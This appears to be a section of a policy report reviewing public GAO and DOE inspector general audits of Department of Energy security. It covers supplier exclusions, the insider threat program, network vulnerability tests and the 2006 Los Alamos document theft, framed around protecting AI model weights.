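The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy's Exposure to Information Technology* (January 2026) provides better evidence on DOE's more recent performance. The auditors worked from September 2022 to March 2025. They found that DOE had made progress but still lacked an accurate inventory of its critical software, so it might be slow to find and fix a compromised product. DOE also did not always assess the technology it bought, even when a vendor had foreign ownership, control or influence, which left it facing "unknown" risks.

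The inspector general suggested that DOE correct the inventory and that three of the sites it reviewed develop and follow proper procedures for assessing purchases. The published summary does not name those sites, so the weapons laboratories may not be among them. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025) lists a related recommendation, that DOE compare the software licenses it uses with those it has bought, mainly to save money. A department that does not know what software it has will also find it harder to tell which suppliers could harm it.

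### Why DOE may never have used the power

Slow approval was probably not the main reason NNSA left the power unused. Officials blamed it in both 2018 and 2019, and it probably did discourage them from acting against the software companies, though the six-month figure was an estimate because DOE had never completed an exclusion. Congress then reduced the delay by allowing lower-level approval, and it also allowed broader exclusions, but NNSA still told GAO that it had no plans to use the power.

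The evidence better supports the view that ordinary purchasing controls made the power seem unnecessary. Contractors could drop a distrusted supplier with little explanation, and in the Kaspersky case a government-wide ban made a separate DOE decision pointless. When everyone already considers a supplier dangerous, either route is usually easier than asking the Secretary for a formal finding.

Leaving the power unused does not show that DOE's ordinary controls were good enough. In 2016, DOE's purchasing database did not include the contractors' suppliers, so officials had to ask each contractor whether it used a particular company. When a contractor quietly drops a supplier, the law's requirement to warn other agencies does not apply, so the supplier might keep selling to them.

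DOE probably did miss some risks. The inspector general thought that with routine assessments, DOE's sites might have monitored some vendors more closely or chosen different ones. Several weapons sites had also left supply-chain risk out of their monitoring strategies in 2022. But NNSA had noticed at least the compromised supplier and the software companies, so missed risks cannot fully explain why the procurement power went unused. Most likely, DOE had easier ways to drop the suppliers it distrusted and did not look hard enough at the rest.

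Better use of the power would have helped only with companies that someone had reason to suspect. It would have done little against the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders got into government networks through software from a supplier agencies trusted.

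## Reviews of earlier reviews: the insider threat program

In 2014, DOE set up a program to spot employees, contractors and visitors who might misuse their access. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), DOE still hadn't met seven of the program's 26 required measures more than eight years later, although independent reviewers had given it nearly 50 findings and recommendations. Insiders matter a great deal for model weights because the people who develop and run a model usually need some access to them.

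### What the program was supposed to do

In October 2011, after a US Army intelligence analyst leaked classified information, the president ordered federal agencies to set up programs against insider threats. The same order created the National Insider Threat Task Force, which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly lead. In 2012, the task force published 26 minimum standards on subjects such as training, access to information and network monitoring.

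The Department of Energy (DOE) order *Insider Threat Program* (2014) set up the department's own insider threat program. It covered threats to people, buildings, equipment and nuclear material as well as to classified information. An insider is anyone with authorized access, which in 2022 meant more than 13,000 federal employees and 120,000 contractor employees. An insider threat need not be deliberate. DOE counted about 250 unclassified insider incidents in 2017 and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were mistakes, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system, but one person had taken nearly $500,000 in bribes.

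The program has three main parts:

- A senior official directs the whole program.
- The Analysis and Referral Center, at headquarters, collects warning signs from security, personnel, cybersecurity and intelligence staff, and refers suspicious cases for investigation.
- Local working groups, made up mainly of contractor employees at the weapons sites, share local information with the center and deal with problems there.

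DOE already had security clearances, armed guards, psychological and medical screening for people in the most sensitive jobs, and rules requiring workers who handle items such as nuclear explosives to keep each other in view. It intended the program to combine the information these systems produced, not to add a new layer of defense. The program's failings therefore don't show that the guards or the clearances had failed too.

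### How GAO used the earlier reviews

GAO worked on the audit from December 2021 to May 2023, at the request of the House Armed Services Committee. The auditors read DOE's plans, contracts and performance records and interviewed officials and contractors responsible for the program at all eight weapons sites. They also drew on four independent assessments:

- Carnegie Mellon University's Insider Threat Center looked at DOE's plans for the new program in March 2015.
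- A NASA group that specializes in evaluating programs compared it with the national standards and DOE's own implementation plan in December 2015.
- DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments compared the 2014 order with the standards in June 2021.
- The task force and related intelligence offices assessed the program several times between 2016 and 2020. Those assessments are classified, but the Director of National Intelligence summarized them in an unclassified memo to the Secretary of Energy in March 2022.

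GAO sorted 45 findings and recommendations from these assessments into nine topics. The largest were the program's structure (eight), training (seven) and communication (six). The total is somewhat arbitrary, because GAO counted Carnegie Mellon's eight main recommendations but not the 35 more detailed ones beneath them, and because some reviewers raised the same problems.

The repeated findings are the most useful evidence, though. Carnegie Mellon and NASA both found gaps in network monitoring in 2015, and the Director of National Intelligence still reported one in 2022. An ordinary audit in 2022 could have found the gap, but it might not have shown that DOE had known about it for seven years.

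DOE could have fixed the problems since the earlier reviews, so GAO asked DOE officials and the local groups about the current situation. Their answers mostly confirmed what the reviewers had found.

### The seven unmet standards

| Required measure | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Train everyone with a clearance within 30 days and then every year | DOE's order did not require annual training, and practice varied by site |
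| Verify that they completed the training | Many contractors kept their own records, which DOE could not fully check |
| Review whether the program follows policy, law and privacy rules | DOE had no formal arrangement for independent reviews |
| Monitor what users do on all classified networks | Monitoring did not cover every network |
| Set procedures for program staff to obtain sensitive information | The order had none for sources such as law enforcement files |
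| Train the program's own staff in privacy and civil liberties law | Training was informal and varied by site |
| Send the Secretary an annual report | DOE had sent none since the report for 2017 |

Of these gaps, a missing record of what people did on a network is more serious than a missing annual report, because it is more likely to let a spy go undetected. User activity monitoring records what a particular person does on a computer, such as opening, copying or exporting files. It is one of the few tools that could catch an authorized user copying model weights.

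DOE had not counted its stand-alone classified networks, so it did not know how far short of the monitoring standard it was. Officials said they had ways to respond to a problem on an unmonitored network, but these depend on someone detecting the problem by other means. The minimum standard applies only to classified networks, so it would not cover an AI model on an open science supercomputer. The task force recommends monitoring unclassified networks too, and DOE planned to cover all of them by 2027.

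A counterintelligence official estimated that the center needed another $50 million for software and equipment, and $5 million for 20 analysts over five years, to meet the standard and cover the unclassified networks. The monitoring contractor's prices, including staff, ranged from about $40 million for 20,000 users to about $68 million for 100,000. Spread over five years, the largest option is roughly $136 per user per year, which seems cheap for protecting nuclear weapon designs.

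GAO did not report finding any spies, and its findings are not evidence that any were working undetected. An agency could meet all 26 standards and still miss a careful insider whose copying looked like ordinary work.

### What DOE did with the advice

In September 2021, NASA told DOE that 16 of the 18 risks and challenges it had identified in 2015 were unresolved. During the original assessment, DOE officials had told NASA that documentation was unnecessary because the program's staff already knew what they should be doing. They also objected that more documentation could lead to more accountability. NASA had an agreement worth about $1.7 million to keep helping until 2025, but it stopped its review in October 2021 because DOE was not acting on its recommendations. A paid adviser has little to gain by stopping early, so this is fairly strong evidence that DOE wasn't taking NASA's advice.

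Carnegie Mellon's reviewers were more positive. They credited DOE with training the program's staff and setting up the local working groups, though they did not think DOE had completed everything they recommended.

DOE kept no list of the reviewers' findings and what it had done about each. Instead, it had written a strategic plan for 2017 to 2020, which officials said drew on the recommendations available at the time. By the end of 2019, DOE had completed 10 of the plan's 55 tasks. It then stopped tracking them. One unfinished task was to update the 2014 order. Staff began drafting another plan, but in 2021 a senior security official told them to stop. Officials also said the office had lost staff.

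DOE officials also said they had delayed the required annual reports partly because they were waiting for the Office of Enterprise Assessments, the inspector general and GAO to finish their independent reviews of the program.

### Why the program stalled

The senior official responsible for the program did not control its most important part, the Analysis and Referral Center. The official worked in DOE's security office (formally the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security), while the center belonged to the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, which provided its staff, money and premises. The center stayed there even though DOE's 2014 plan had placed it there only on a limited basis.

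According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023), the senior official told inspectors that he lacked the clearance to enter the intelligence offices. He also had no classified account for receiving emails about the center's referrals, and an intelligence official said the senior official had never asked for one. He relied on the center's deputy director to tell him about the most severe cases.

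Counterintelligence officials told GAO that the insider threat program did not need access to their records and should not receive information about their investigations. Their concern was reasonable, because a suspect might hear about an investigation if too many people know of it. But counterintelligence officials could have told the senior official how many referrals were open and how long each had been waiting for an answer, without revealing the details of any investigation.

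DOE staff interviewed by NASA in 2015 wanted the insider threat program moved to the Secretary's office. In 2022, the Director of National Intelligence recommended a stand-alone program under neither security nor counterintelligence. In February 2023, the Secretary kept the senior official's position in the security office but gave it to the head of that office.

Contractors' duties were also unclear. The 2014 order required them to give the program data and other support as set out in their contracts, but it did not specify what to share, when or with whom. DOE had written more detailed guidance for the local groups, but sites did not have to follow it. Sandia's contract did not include the order. DOE had left room for contractors to disagree about what they had to do, as it had with the checks on subcontractors' cybersecurity.

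DOE also told the sites they were responsible for managing their own insider risk. Some local responsibility makes sense because a supervisor who knows an employee can spot a change in behavior, and a site can suspend someone's access faster than headquarters can. But a local group may not know that the same person caused concern at another laboratory.

The local groups had no dedicated funding, and one described its work as an "unfunded mandate." Some of their leaders wanted more money, while others said they generally had enough. The program office at headquarters had an average budget of $3 million a year, which DOE proposed cutting to $1 million for fiscal year 2023 to fund other security work. DOE had never worked out what the whole program needed, and members of one review team told GAO that DOE would not know how to allocate more money if it got it.

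### How a warning could get lost

Suppose that an engineer at a weapons laboratory has large debts, argues with managers and begins copying files that the job does not require. Under the arrangements that GAO and the inspector general described, the signs could fail to come together like this:

1. A coworker notices the engineer's behavior but has had no recent training. The program's website does not explain properly how to report it.
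2. The personnel office knows about the arguments, and the security office knows about the debts. They keep their records in separate systems. One local group's leader told GAO that the center's system did not accept information unrelated to counterintelligence.
3. The local working group learns some of this but does not tell the center. One group's leader said that the site reported nothing to the center directly.
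4. The center may detect the copying, if it monitors that network. Without the local information, the copying may look like ordinary work. If it does look suspicious, the center sends a referral to the site.
5. The local group does not report back. The center's staff ask for news by phone or email, often without keeping a record.
6. The senior official, who could press the site for an answer, never learns of the referral.

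Neither GAO nor the inspector general described a real case that went wrong in all these ways. The local group might stop the engineer without help from headquarters. The center matters most when each sign looks harmless by itself, or when nobody at the site is looking. Even a good referral system can't undo a completed theft, such as the removal of classified files from Los Alamos in 2006.

The DOE Office of Inspector General found four referrals on which the center had received no updates from the local groups. The public version of its report redacts the total number of referrals, so four could be a large share or a small one. The center's director told inspectors that contractors sometimes withheld information because they feared losing the contract. This is plausible, but the inspectors list interviews only with headquarters staff, so they seem not to have heard it from the contractors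 themselves.

### The 2024 order

DOE issued a replacement order in December 2024, more than ten years after the first. In the Department of Energy's *Insider Threat Program* (2024), most of the steps where a warning could get lost have a rule attached:

- Local groups must include people from personnel, physical security, cybersecurity and counterintelligence, and must share relevant information among themselves.
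- They must report "significant and substantiated" concerns to the center in 11 categories, including espionage, unexplained wealth and misuse of computers. One of the examples is the unauthorized transfer of digital data.
- They must confirm that they have received a referral and update the center every 30 days until they resolve it.
- Employees, subcontractors and guest researchers who stay for six months or longer must have training within 30 days and then every year.
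- Monitoring on classified systems must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and keep copies of files, and to set off alerts.

A few of these rules leave a lot to judgment. A group required to report only substantiated concerns could hold back the weak signals that the center is supposed to combine. DOE requires monitoring on unclassified networks only where it is feasible and the senior official considers it appropriate.

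Counterintelligence staff also have a "right of first refusal," meaning that they review each incident for links to espionage or terrorism before any other office acts. This could prevent a personnel manager from accidentally tipping off a spy. The order makes an exception for urgent cases, such as possible injury or the loss of government assets. Copying model weights might not count as a loss, since the laboratory would still have the original. A site guarding weights would need to decide in advance whether the exception covers copying, because a thief could copy the file before the offices agree on who should act.

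DOE gave its offices and sites 180 days to carry out the order, or to submit a schedule if they could not. Contracting officers had the same 180 days to add the order to contracts. The change to the Los Alamos contract came about seven months after that deadline.

Contractors must evaluate their own insider threat programs through their assurance systems. The insider threat order refers them to DOE's security planning order for how often to do this, but DOE cancelled that planning order on August 5, 2026. The replacement, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), combines eight older security orders into one and leaves more room for local decisions about risk. It keeps the 2024 insider threat rules in force and requires contractors to assess their security performance "regularly."

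### GAO's seven recommendations

DOE agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations in 2023, and the online record for GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) lists five as closed and implemented. GAO closed one because DOE had resumed its annual reports, issuing them for 2022 and 2023. It closed the other four mainly because of the text of the new order. For example, GAO had asked DOE to identify all the resources that support the program, and it closed that recommendation because the order directs the senior official to ensure that DOE's offices do so. As with NNSA's cybersecurity directive, the closures show that DOE wrote better rules but do not yet show that people follow them.

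The two recommendations still open ask for the things DOE had been worst at:

- **Tracking reviewers' findings.** By March 2026, DOE had a strategy that listed planned responses to GAO and the inspector general. It said it would also build a tracker for the recommendations of all the independent reviewers, with quarterly updates. GAO was still watching for this in May.
- **Assessing resources.** The order tells a committee of senior officials to recommend to the Secretary where the money should go. In March, GAO was waiting to see what they would recommend and whether the program would get any more money or staff.

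GAO rated both as partially addressed, and its notes record no later change. The Department of Energy had already listed the strategy among the program's immediate aims in slides it presented in May 2023, so progress has been slow. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that GAO's 2024 letter to the Secretary included two priority recommendations on insider threats. GAO has since closed those two, and the two still open don't have priority status, so they may get less of the Secretary's attention.

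Even if all seven recommendations were closed, DOE might not have met the seven standards, because none of the recommendations directly calls for DOE to monitor every classified network. GAO's notes don't show whether DOE has finished counting those networks.

### The move to counterintelligence

DOE has also moved the insider threat program since it wrote the 2024 order. A February 23 order on DOE's intelligence work (Department of Energy, 2026) lists the director of the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence as the program's senior official. It cites a September 2025 memo that approved moving the program there from the security office. GAO's spring 2026 notes do not mention the move.

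The move should fix much of the split that GAO criticized. The senior official now runs the office that operates and pays for the center, and will have no trouble getting into the building. But the move goes against the 2022 advice to keep the program separate from both security and counterintelligence. Most of the incidents DOE reported in 2017 were mistakes, and a counterintelligence office may be less interested in careless employees than in spies. The security and personnel offices could also now be the ones that get too little information.

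Outside checks may also get harder. The February order requires the director to cooperate with GAO and the inspector general while applying a "need-to-know standard, as appropriate." Some secrecy is unavoidable in this work, but auditors will need to see the center's referrals to tell whether sites answer them within 30 days.

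## Tests of working networks

Auditors who test DOE's computers keep finding faults that auditors have already reported. The latest annual results, in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), include 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, 13 of which repeat findings from earlier years. GAO has closed most of its recent recommendations on NNSA's cybersecurity and on insider threats because DOE wrote new rules, but tests are better evidence than new rules of whether the computers are safer.

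### Los Alamos's unclassified network in 2008

After several security lapses at Los Alamos, GAO tested two of the laboratory's networks. GAO's *Information Security* (2008) covers the one that held sensitive but unclassified information, such as export-controlled technology and employees' personal records. The laboratory's unclassified network had more than 25,000 devices and 13,000 users, and in 2007 it blocked over 10 million outside probes a month.

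The auditors found weaknesses in how the network identified users, encrypted data, recorded activity and controlled changes to its hardware and software. For example, Los Alamos had a strong login system, but a user who had logged in through it once could set up a simple password as another way to reach some sensitive information. The laboratory also left sensitive applications out of its vulnerability scans. At the site itself, the auditors saw inadequate fencing and lax control of vehicles entering.

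In May 2008, 688 foreign nationals had access to this network. Of these, 301 came from countries that DOE classed as sensitive, such as China, India and Russia, and a significant number could log in remotely. The numbers worried laboratory and NNSA officials because of the information on the network, and Los Alamos had begun to limit access. Research laboratories normally have foreign staff, and such access isn't evidence of spying.

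GAO considered the lack of a proper security program a key reason for the technical faults. Los Alamos had assessed its risks in June 2007 but had left out those its own vulnerability tests had found. DOE's independent oversight office and NNSA's site office had already reported many of the problems. The laboratory had spent about $51.4 million on protecting the network from fiscal year 2001 through 2007. Its cybersecurity officials called the funding inadequate, while NNSA officials said the laboratory had not justified its requests for more.

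### Los Alamos's classified network in 2009

GAO's *Information Security* (2009) covers the network that Los Alamos used to simulate nuclear weapons and store secret design information. The network had about 3,900 computers and other devices and 3,800 users, and the laboratory kept it separate from its other networks. The auditors examined five systems that were critical to the weapons work.

Federal officials had just certified a large repair effort there. In July 2007, after the removal of classified files from the laboratory, the Secretary of Energy ordered its contractor to take 14 corrective actions by December 2008. The contractor faced fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day if it disobeyed. In January 2009, NNSA's site office confirmed that the contractor had completed all 14. GAO did its work between November 2008 and July 2009 and still found significant weaknesses:

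- The laboratory did not always manage passwords securely.
- It gave users more access than their jobs required.
- It did not always encrypt data as NNSA's policy required.
- It recorded logins but failed to record some other activity.
- It did not deal effectively with certain software vulnerabilities.

Because the network was isolated, the auditors considered a knowledgeable insider the main danger. Los Alamos neither marked the classification of individual files on the network nor kept an inventory of them, so it could not tell whether insiders were opening classified files they had no right to see. Model weights should be easier to track because a model consists of a few very large files rather than many documents, but someone still has to record who reads them.

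Los Alamos had tested its own systems and found 104 weaknesses in the five that GAO examined, but it had not yet written plans to correct them. GAO's independent tests then found numerous vulnerabilities that the laboratory had missed. One likely reason is that the laboratory based its tests on its written security plans, which left out certain technical protections in the areas where the weaknesses were. A site that tests only what is in its plan can pass its own tests and still have weaknesses that the plan doesn't cover.

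Another cause was that each division at Los Alamos secured its own computers, and the central cybersecurity group had no authority to make divisions follow the laboratory's policies. NNSA's site office had two full-time staff overseeing all of the laboratory's cybersecurity. NNSA officials thought it needed four, but the site office's manager disagreed, and the office had never done a full staffing review. Officials also doubted that the improvements would last once the order's fines no longer applied. Los Alamos planned to sustain them through its contractor assurance system and NNSA's annual evaluations, both of which GAO had already found weak.

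The laboratory spent about $433 million on the classified network between fiscal years 2001 and 2008, in 2009 dollars:

| Purpose | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing | $322 million | 74% |
| Expanding the network | $48 million | 11% |
| Core cybersecurity program | $45 million | 10% |
| Special initiatives | $19 million | 4% |

The small share for security is weak evidence of neglect, because supercomputers are expensive (one cost about $98 million) and the $45 million leaves out some security costs that the laboratory could not separate from those of its unclassified network. But for fiscal year 2008, the laboratory requested $27 million for cybersecurity on both networks and received $18 million, which was still $3 million more than the year before. It said the shortfall would limit its ability to keep an inventory and install patches (software makers' fixes for known flaws).

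Los Alamos expanded the network partly to get rid of removable disks and drives, which had been involved in all of its high-profile security incidents. This was sensible, but it also moved more secrets onto a network with the weaknesses GAO found.

### The inspector general's annual tests

These two audits are too old to describe Los Alamos today. The inspector general's annual evaluations of DOE's unclassified systems are more current, and the fullest recent public one is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), which covers fiscal year 2024. Testers scanned networks, servers and workstations, examined how sites controlled access, and checked whether earlier faults were gone. They worked at 29 locations across DOE, some of them under NNSA, and found several kinds of weakness:

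- Nine locations had numerous devices with missing patches or with software that its makers no longer supported. At one of them, the unsupported software left serious vulnerabilities on 58 of the 62 workstations tested.
- Several sites gave people access without proper approval or gave them more than they needed, and one was slow to remove it after they left. At another, system administrators could read details of personnel security files.
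- Four locations had firewall rules that let too much through.
- One location kept five separate inventories of a single system's components, and eight listed components weren't there.
- Three locations had gaps in their activity logs, and one site had not assessed the security of one of its systems since 2019.

KPMG, which does some of this work for the inspector general, also rated six of the sites on a five-level scale. At level 3, a site applies its policies consistently. At level 4, it also measures how well they work, and the White House budget office treats that level as effective. The results were uneven:

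| Protection | Sites rated effective, out of six |
|---|---|
| Strong login for users with special privileges | 5 |
| Inventory of information systems | 4 |
| Inventory of software | 2 |
| Finding and patching vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Inventory of hardware | 1 |
| Detecting and analyzing incidents | 1 |
| Control of privileged accounts | 0 |
| Continuous monitoring strategy | 0 |
| Preventing data exfiltration | 0 |

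The last row bears most directly on model weights, because data exfiltration means moving data out of a network without permission. The result is slightly less bad than it looks, since three of the six sites were at level 3, meaning they used protections consistently but lacked good measures of how well those protections worked. The other three were lower, two of them at the bottom level, where a site has no formal approach.

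One of the two sites had the highest possible rating for managing security risks at every level of the organization and for having a central view of them, but the lowest rating for its inventories of hardware and software. It is hard to see how its managers could have had a good view of the risks without knowing what equipment they had.

The testers chose locations and systems by judgment, so the DOE Office of Inspector General warns that the weaknesses may not be representative of DOE as a whole. It also leaves out the sites' names, so a reader cannot tell whether a weakness was found at a weapons laboratory or a small administrative office. A reported vulnerability does not mean that someone broke in, and the testers did not determine for every vulnerability whether anyone had exploited it. Much of the detail is not public, including all of a separate letter on the same year's results,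 the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

The biggest gap in the annual evaluations is that they do not cover classified networks, where a weapons laboratory would probably keep its most sensitive models. Classified systems may well be better protected, since they are usually cut off from the internet and everyone who uses them needs a clearance. But GAO's 2009 audit is probably still the best detailed public evidence on a classified network.

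The DOE Office of Inspector General also tested the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a much smaller agency that regulates electricity and gas markets. *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that the testers found no weaknesses there. The commission had an easier job because it doesn't run dozens of laboratories and plants through contractors, but its result shows that these tests don't always find weaknesses.

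### How many faults come back

The 13 repeat findings in fiscal year 2025 made up 39 percent of that year's total. The DOE Office of Inspector General made 73 recommendations that year, and managers at two locations rejected nine of them. The public summary gives little detail about the faults, except that KPMG called weak access controls on several DOE financial systems a "significant deficiency." Among other failures, managers had not responded to changes in risk or noticed that people had access they did not need.

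DOE's record of fixing older problems is erratic. Figures in the DOE Office of Inspector General's 2025 report show that DOE closed 77 percent of earlier recommendations in fiscal year 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 62 percent in 2023 and 30 percent (19 of 63) in 2024. Three sites asked the inspector general not to retest their old faults that year because they hadn't finished fixing them.

FCW's *Energy Department's cybersecurity program features critical weaknesses, report says* (2023) gives 35 new recommendations for fiscal year 2022, and the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2024) gives 39 for 2023. The number rose to 79 in 2024. This doesn't prove that security got worse, because the testers don't examine the same systems each year and the 2024 total includes recommendations from other audits. One of those audits, of a DOE agency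 that sells hydroelectric power in the Northwest, produced 18 recommendations. Without them, the total would still have risen to 61.

Retesting the same site is a better way to tell whether things are improving. The inspector general describes one such retest. In 2023, testers found more than 510 vulnerabilities from missing patches on 10 of a site's 15 servers. A year later, they found 660 on 17 of 18 servers. The total rose partly because they tested three more servers, and the average per server tested rose only from about 34 to 37. But the share of servers with these vulnerabilities rose from two-thirds to nearly all, even though the site's managers already knew about the problem.

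### The KPMG audit of 2026

A governance audit that became public in June 2026 helps explain why such faults persist. KPMG checked whether DOE's management of cybersecurity and information technology met federal and departmental requirements, but did not test networks. It found eight areas for improvement, and DOE agreed with all 11 recommendations. Only a summary of the audit is public, in the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026).

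Some of DOE's contracts and policies were out of date, so contractors could be working under old security requirements. The department also lacked a complete inventory of its information systems and had not fully set up a program to monitor risks. Headquarters did not do enough to check that the data it requested from its offices was complete and accurate.

These problems make it hard for headquarters to tell whether sites are improving. Without a full inventory, it can't calculate what share of its systems have current patches. If it doesn't check the figures sites submit, a site with poor records can look as safe as one with good security.

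The out-of-date contracts fit what the testers found at the sites. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that in fiscal year 2024, four of the six sites KPMG rated were still running 82 of their 101 systems under a version of NIST's security requirements withdrawn in September 2021. At least 57 of those systems handled sensitive unclassified information. The sites said they lacked resources or had given priority to fixing other weaknesses. Fixing other weaknesses first may have been right in some cases, since installing a missing patch can matter more than updating paperwork.

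### When DOE says "closed" and GAO says "open"

Each year, the Department of Energy (DOE) must tell Congress which recommendations GAO and the inspector general consider open and what it has done about them. In its *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting*, part of its fiscal year 2027 budget request, DOE says it calls a recommendation closed when it "believes it has taken the appropriate corrective actions." As of October 1, 2025, DOE considered dozens of recommendations closed that GAO still considered open.

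In 2019, GAO recommended that DOE develop a department-wide strategy for managing cybersecurity risk. DOE reported that it had finished the work in June 2021. In May 2025, GAO wrote to DOE's chief information officer about nine open recommendations, two of them priorities, and used the missing strategy as an example. GAO still considered the recommendation open on October 1, 2025, the latest date in DOE's published lists. By then, the two agencies had disagreed for more than four years about whether DOE had done the work. GAO may have closed the recommendation since.

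GAO can list a recommendation as open after an agency has done the work, because GAO needs time and evidence to close it. The Department of Energy's list includes four recommendations on the insider threat program that DOE considered finished but GAO did not. GAO has since accepted two of them as finished. DOE also marks two entries as closed even though it describes the corrective work as ongoing, which is probably a clerical error but suggests that nobody checked the list carefully.

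The inspector general is stricter about closing recommendations on unclassified systems, since testers can go back and check whether the fault is still there. In May 2025, DOE reported finishing work on at least 13 recommendations from the previous year's tests, but the inspector general still counted them as open that October. Because testers can recheck a fault, an inspector general's closure is usually stronger evidence than GAO's closure of a recommendation to write a directive. But it covers only the fault the testers found, and the same fault can exist on a server they never looked at.

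A 2023 inspector general's report on how Los Alamos managed its unclassified cybersecurity also had two recommendations still open in October 2025. DOE says it finished work on them in December 2025, more than 17 years after GAO first reported on the laboratory's unclassified network.

### How faults survive a closed recommendation

After GAO closes a recommendation to write a policy, DOE still has to put the policy into its contracts, and sites need people and tools to carry it out.

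A site can also follow its policy and still be vulnerable because the policy is poor. The DOE Office of Inspector General found two sites that counted the deadline for fixing a vulnerability from the day they discovered it, and one of them was following its program office's cybersecurity plan. NIST recommends setting priorities by the day the software maker released the fix. Under the sites' method, a site that scans rarely could discover a flaw months late, fix it promptly and report that it had met its deadline.

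Sometimes a policy is sound but the tool meant to carry it out fails. At two sites, software meant to install patches automatically did not work as intended. Another site had accidentally left a range of network addresses out of its scans, so its reports would not have shown the devices there that still had factory-set passwords. Managers who saw only those reports could honestly believe that the problem was gone.

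Weaknesses can also persist when responsibility is unclear or the security team lacks authority. At one location, two organizations each thought the other was responsible for fixing vulnerabilities, and workstations went unpatched. At another, 13 of 25 sampled privileged users had missed their yearly specialized training but kept their accounts because the cybersecurity team had no authority to disable them. The central team at Los Alamos similarly lacked authority in 2009.

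Even a site that does all of this well will have new faults next year, because researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in software. Some repeat findings are therefore almost unavoidable, since a site that patches quickly may still have a few vulnerable machines on the day of a test. New flaws are a weaker excuse for a system that should have been switched off long ago. The DOE Office of Inspector General describes one that a site last authorized in 2014. The site began renewing the authorization in fiscal year 2017 but never finished, partly because it had decided to retire the system. The system was still running in 2024, and many of its weaknesses had not been addressed.

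### What would show real improvement

The most convincing evidence would be repeated tests of the same systems, with results given as a share of the machines tested. If 94 percent of a site's servers lacked patches one year and 10 percent did the next, the site would clearly have improved, regardless of its recommendation count. DOE could publish such figures without naming the site or describing the flaws.

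It would also help to know how long sites take to install a patch after its release, and how much outside testers find that a site's own staff missed. The second measure matters because DOE relies heavily on contractors to check themselves. Outside testers found a great deal at Los Alamos in 2009. If they now found almost nothing new at a site, the case for trusting that contractor's reports would be much stronger.

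Testers could put a harmless file the size of a model's weights on a protected system and, without warning the site's security staff, try to copy it out. This would show directly whether the site could catch someone stealing a large file, which none of these figures would do. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments already has the authority to run unannounced tests of this general kind. The testers would record whether anyone noticed the copying, how long that took, and whether staff stopped it before it was complete.

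## Inquiries after security failures

In 2006, a subcontractor's employee at Los Alamos copied classified documents and took them home, and the laboratory found out only after local police came across the documents. In 2012, three protesters cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Inquiries found that in both cases staff had known about important weaknesses for months.

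### Classified files taken from Los Alamos in 2006

In September 2005, Los Alamos began a project to scan classified documents into an archive that weapons researchers could search. A subcontractor's employee did most of the scanning in a vault-type room, a secured room for classified material. The work ended in August 2006. On October 17, police investigating a drug case searched the former employee's home and found a flash drive with images of classified documents, along with several hundred pages with classified markings.

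Los Alamos should already have made this kind of copying impossible, because after an earlier loss in 1999 the Secretary of Energy had ordered it and similar laboratories to block any transfer of classified information to unclassified devices. But the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* reports that nobody had disabled the USB ports on the classified computers in that room. The laboratory had bought locking racks for such computers after an incident in 2002, then decided that racks inside a vault didn't need locks. A locked rack would most likely have kept the employee away from the ports. The employee also had access to a high-speed classified printer that the job did not require, and the room was so noisy that co-workers could not hear it running.

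Some of the laboratory's computer specialists knew about the ports. In emails in March and April 2006, copied to NNSA's site office, they worried that the laboratory had no common way to secure them. One wrote that it would be simple to plug in a recording device.

Several people and offices should have checked the room:

- The security officer for that classified network covered 22 square miles and about 150 users. The officer rarely visited the room and did not know about the scanning project.
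- Deputies did most of the officer's work, and some both ran the computers and enforced the security rules on them. A partial count suggested that 62 percent of the people in such jobs across the laboratory could be supervising their own work.
- NNSA's site office had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to review the laboratory's systems. They approved written security plans but did not visit to see whether the plans were accurate.
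- DOE's independent inspectors normally examined the classified systems every two years but had not done so for about four.

DOE's and the laboratory's attempts to fix earlier security problems contributed to the inspectors' delay. In 2004, the laboratory's director halted operations over security and safety problems, and DOE then opened the contract to new bidders. Inspections paused during both the shutdown and the change of contractor, which helped postpone a review that might have found the open ports.

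The DOE Office of Inspector General thought the root cause was probably the employee's clear violation of the rules. That may be so, but controls against insiders are meant to stop people who break rules. The office also found that neither DOE nor NNSA had ever added the 1999 order on ports to its written cybersecurity policy.

### GAO's 2008 review of Los Alamos

GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) examined whether the laboratory's security repairs would last. Some of the repairs were substantial. Los Alamos had cut the number of tracked classified disks and drives in use from 87,000 in 2003 to about 4,300, destroyed nearly 30,000 classified weapon parts, and reduced its vault-type rooms from 142 to 111. Other changes improved security less than they seemed to. For example, the laboratory closed 77 buildings in fiscal year 2007, but only two of them had contained anything classified.

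GAO doubted that the improvements would last because earlier ones had not. The 2004 shutdown had lasted up to 10 months and cost as much as $370 million. A new contractor took over in June 2006. The police made their discovery four months later, although most of the scanning had taken place under the old contractor. Federal reviewers raised concerns about the laboratory's self-assessments of security in five of the six fiscal years from 2003 to 2008.

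The laboratory's managers planned to rely on the Secretary's compliance order, the contractor assurance system and NNSA's annual performance awards. The order would expire in December 2008, and a federal official expected the assurance system to need another three or four years. That left the awards, which GAO considered the most promising of the three but badly designed.

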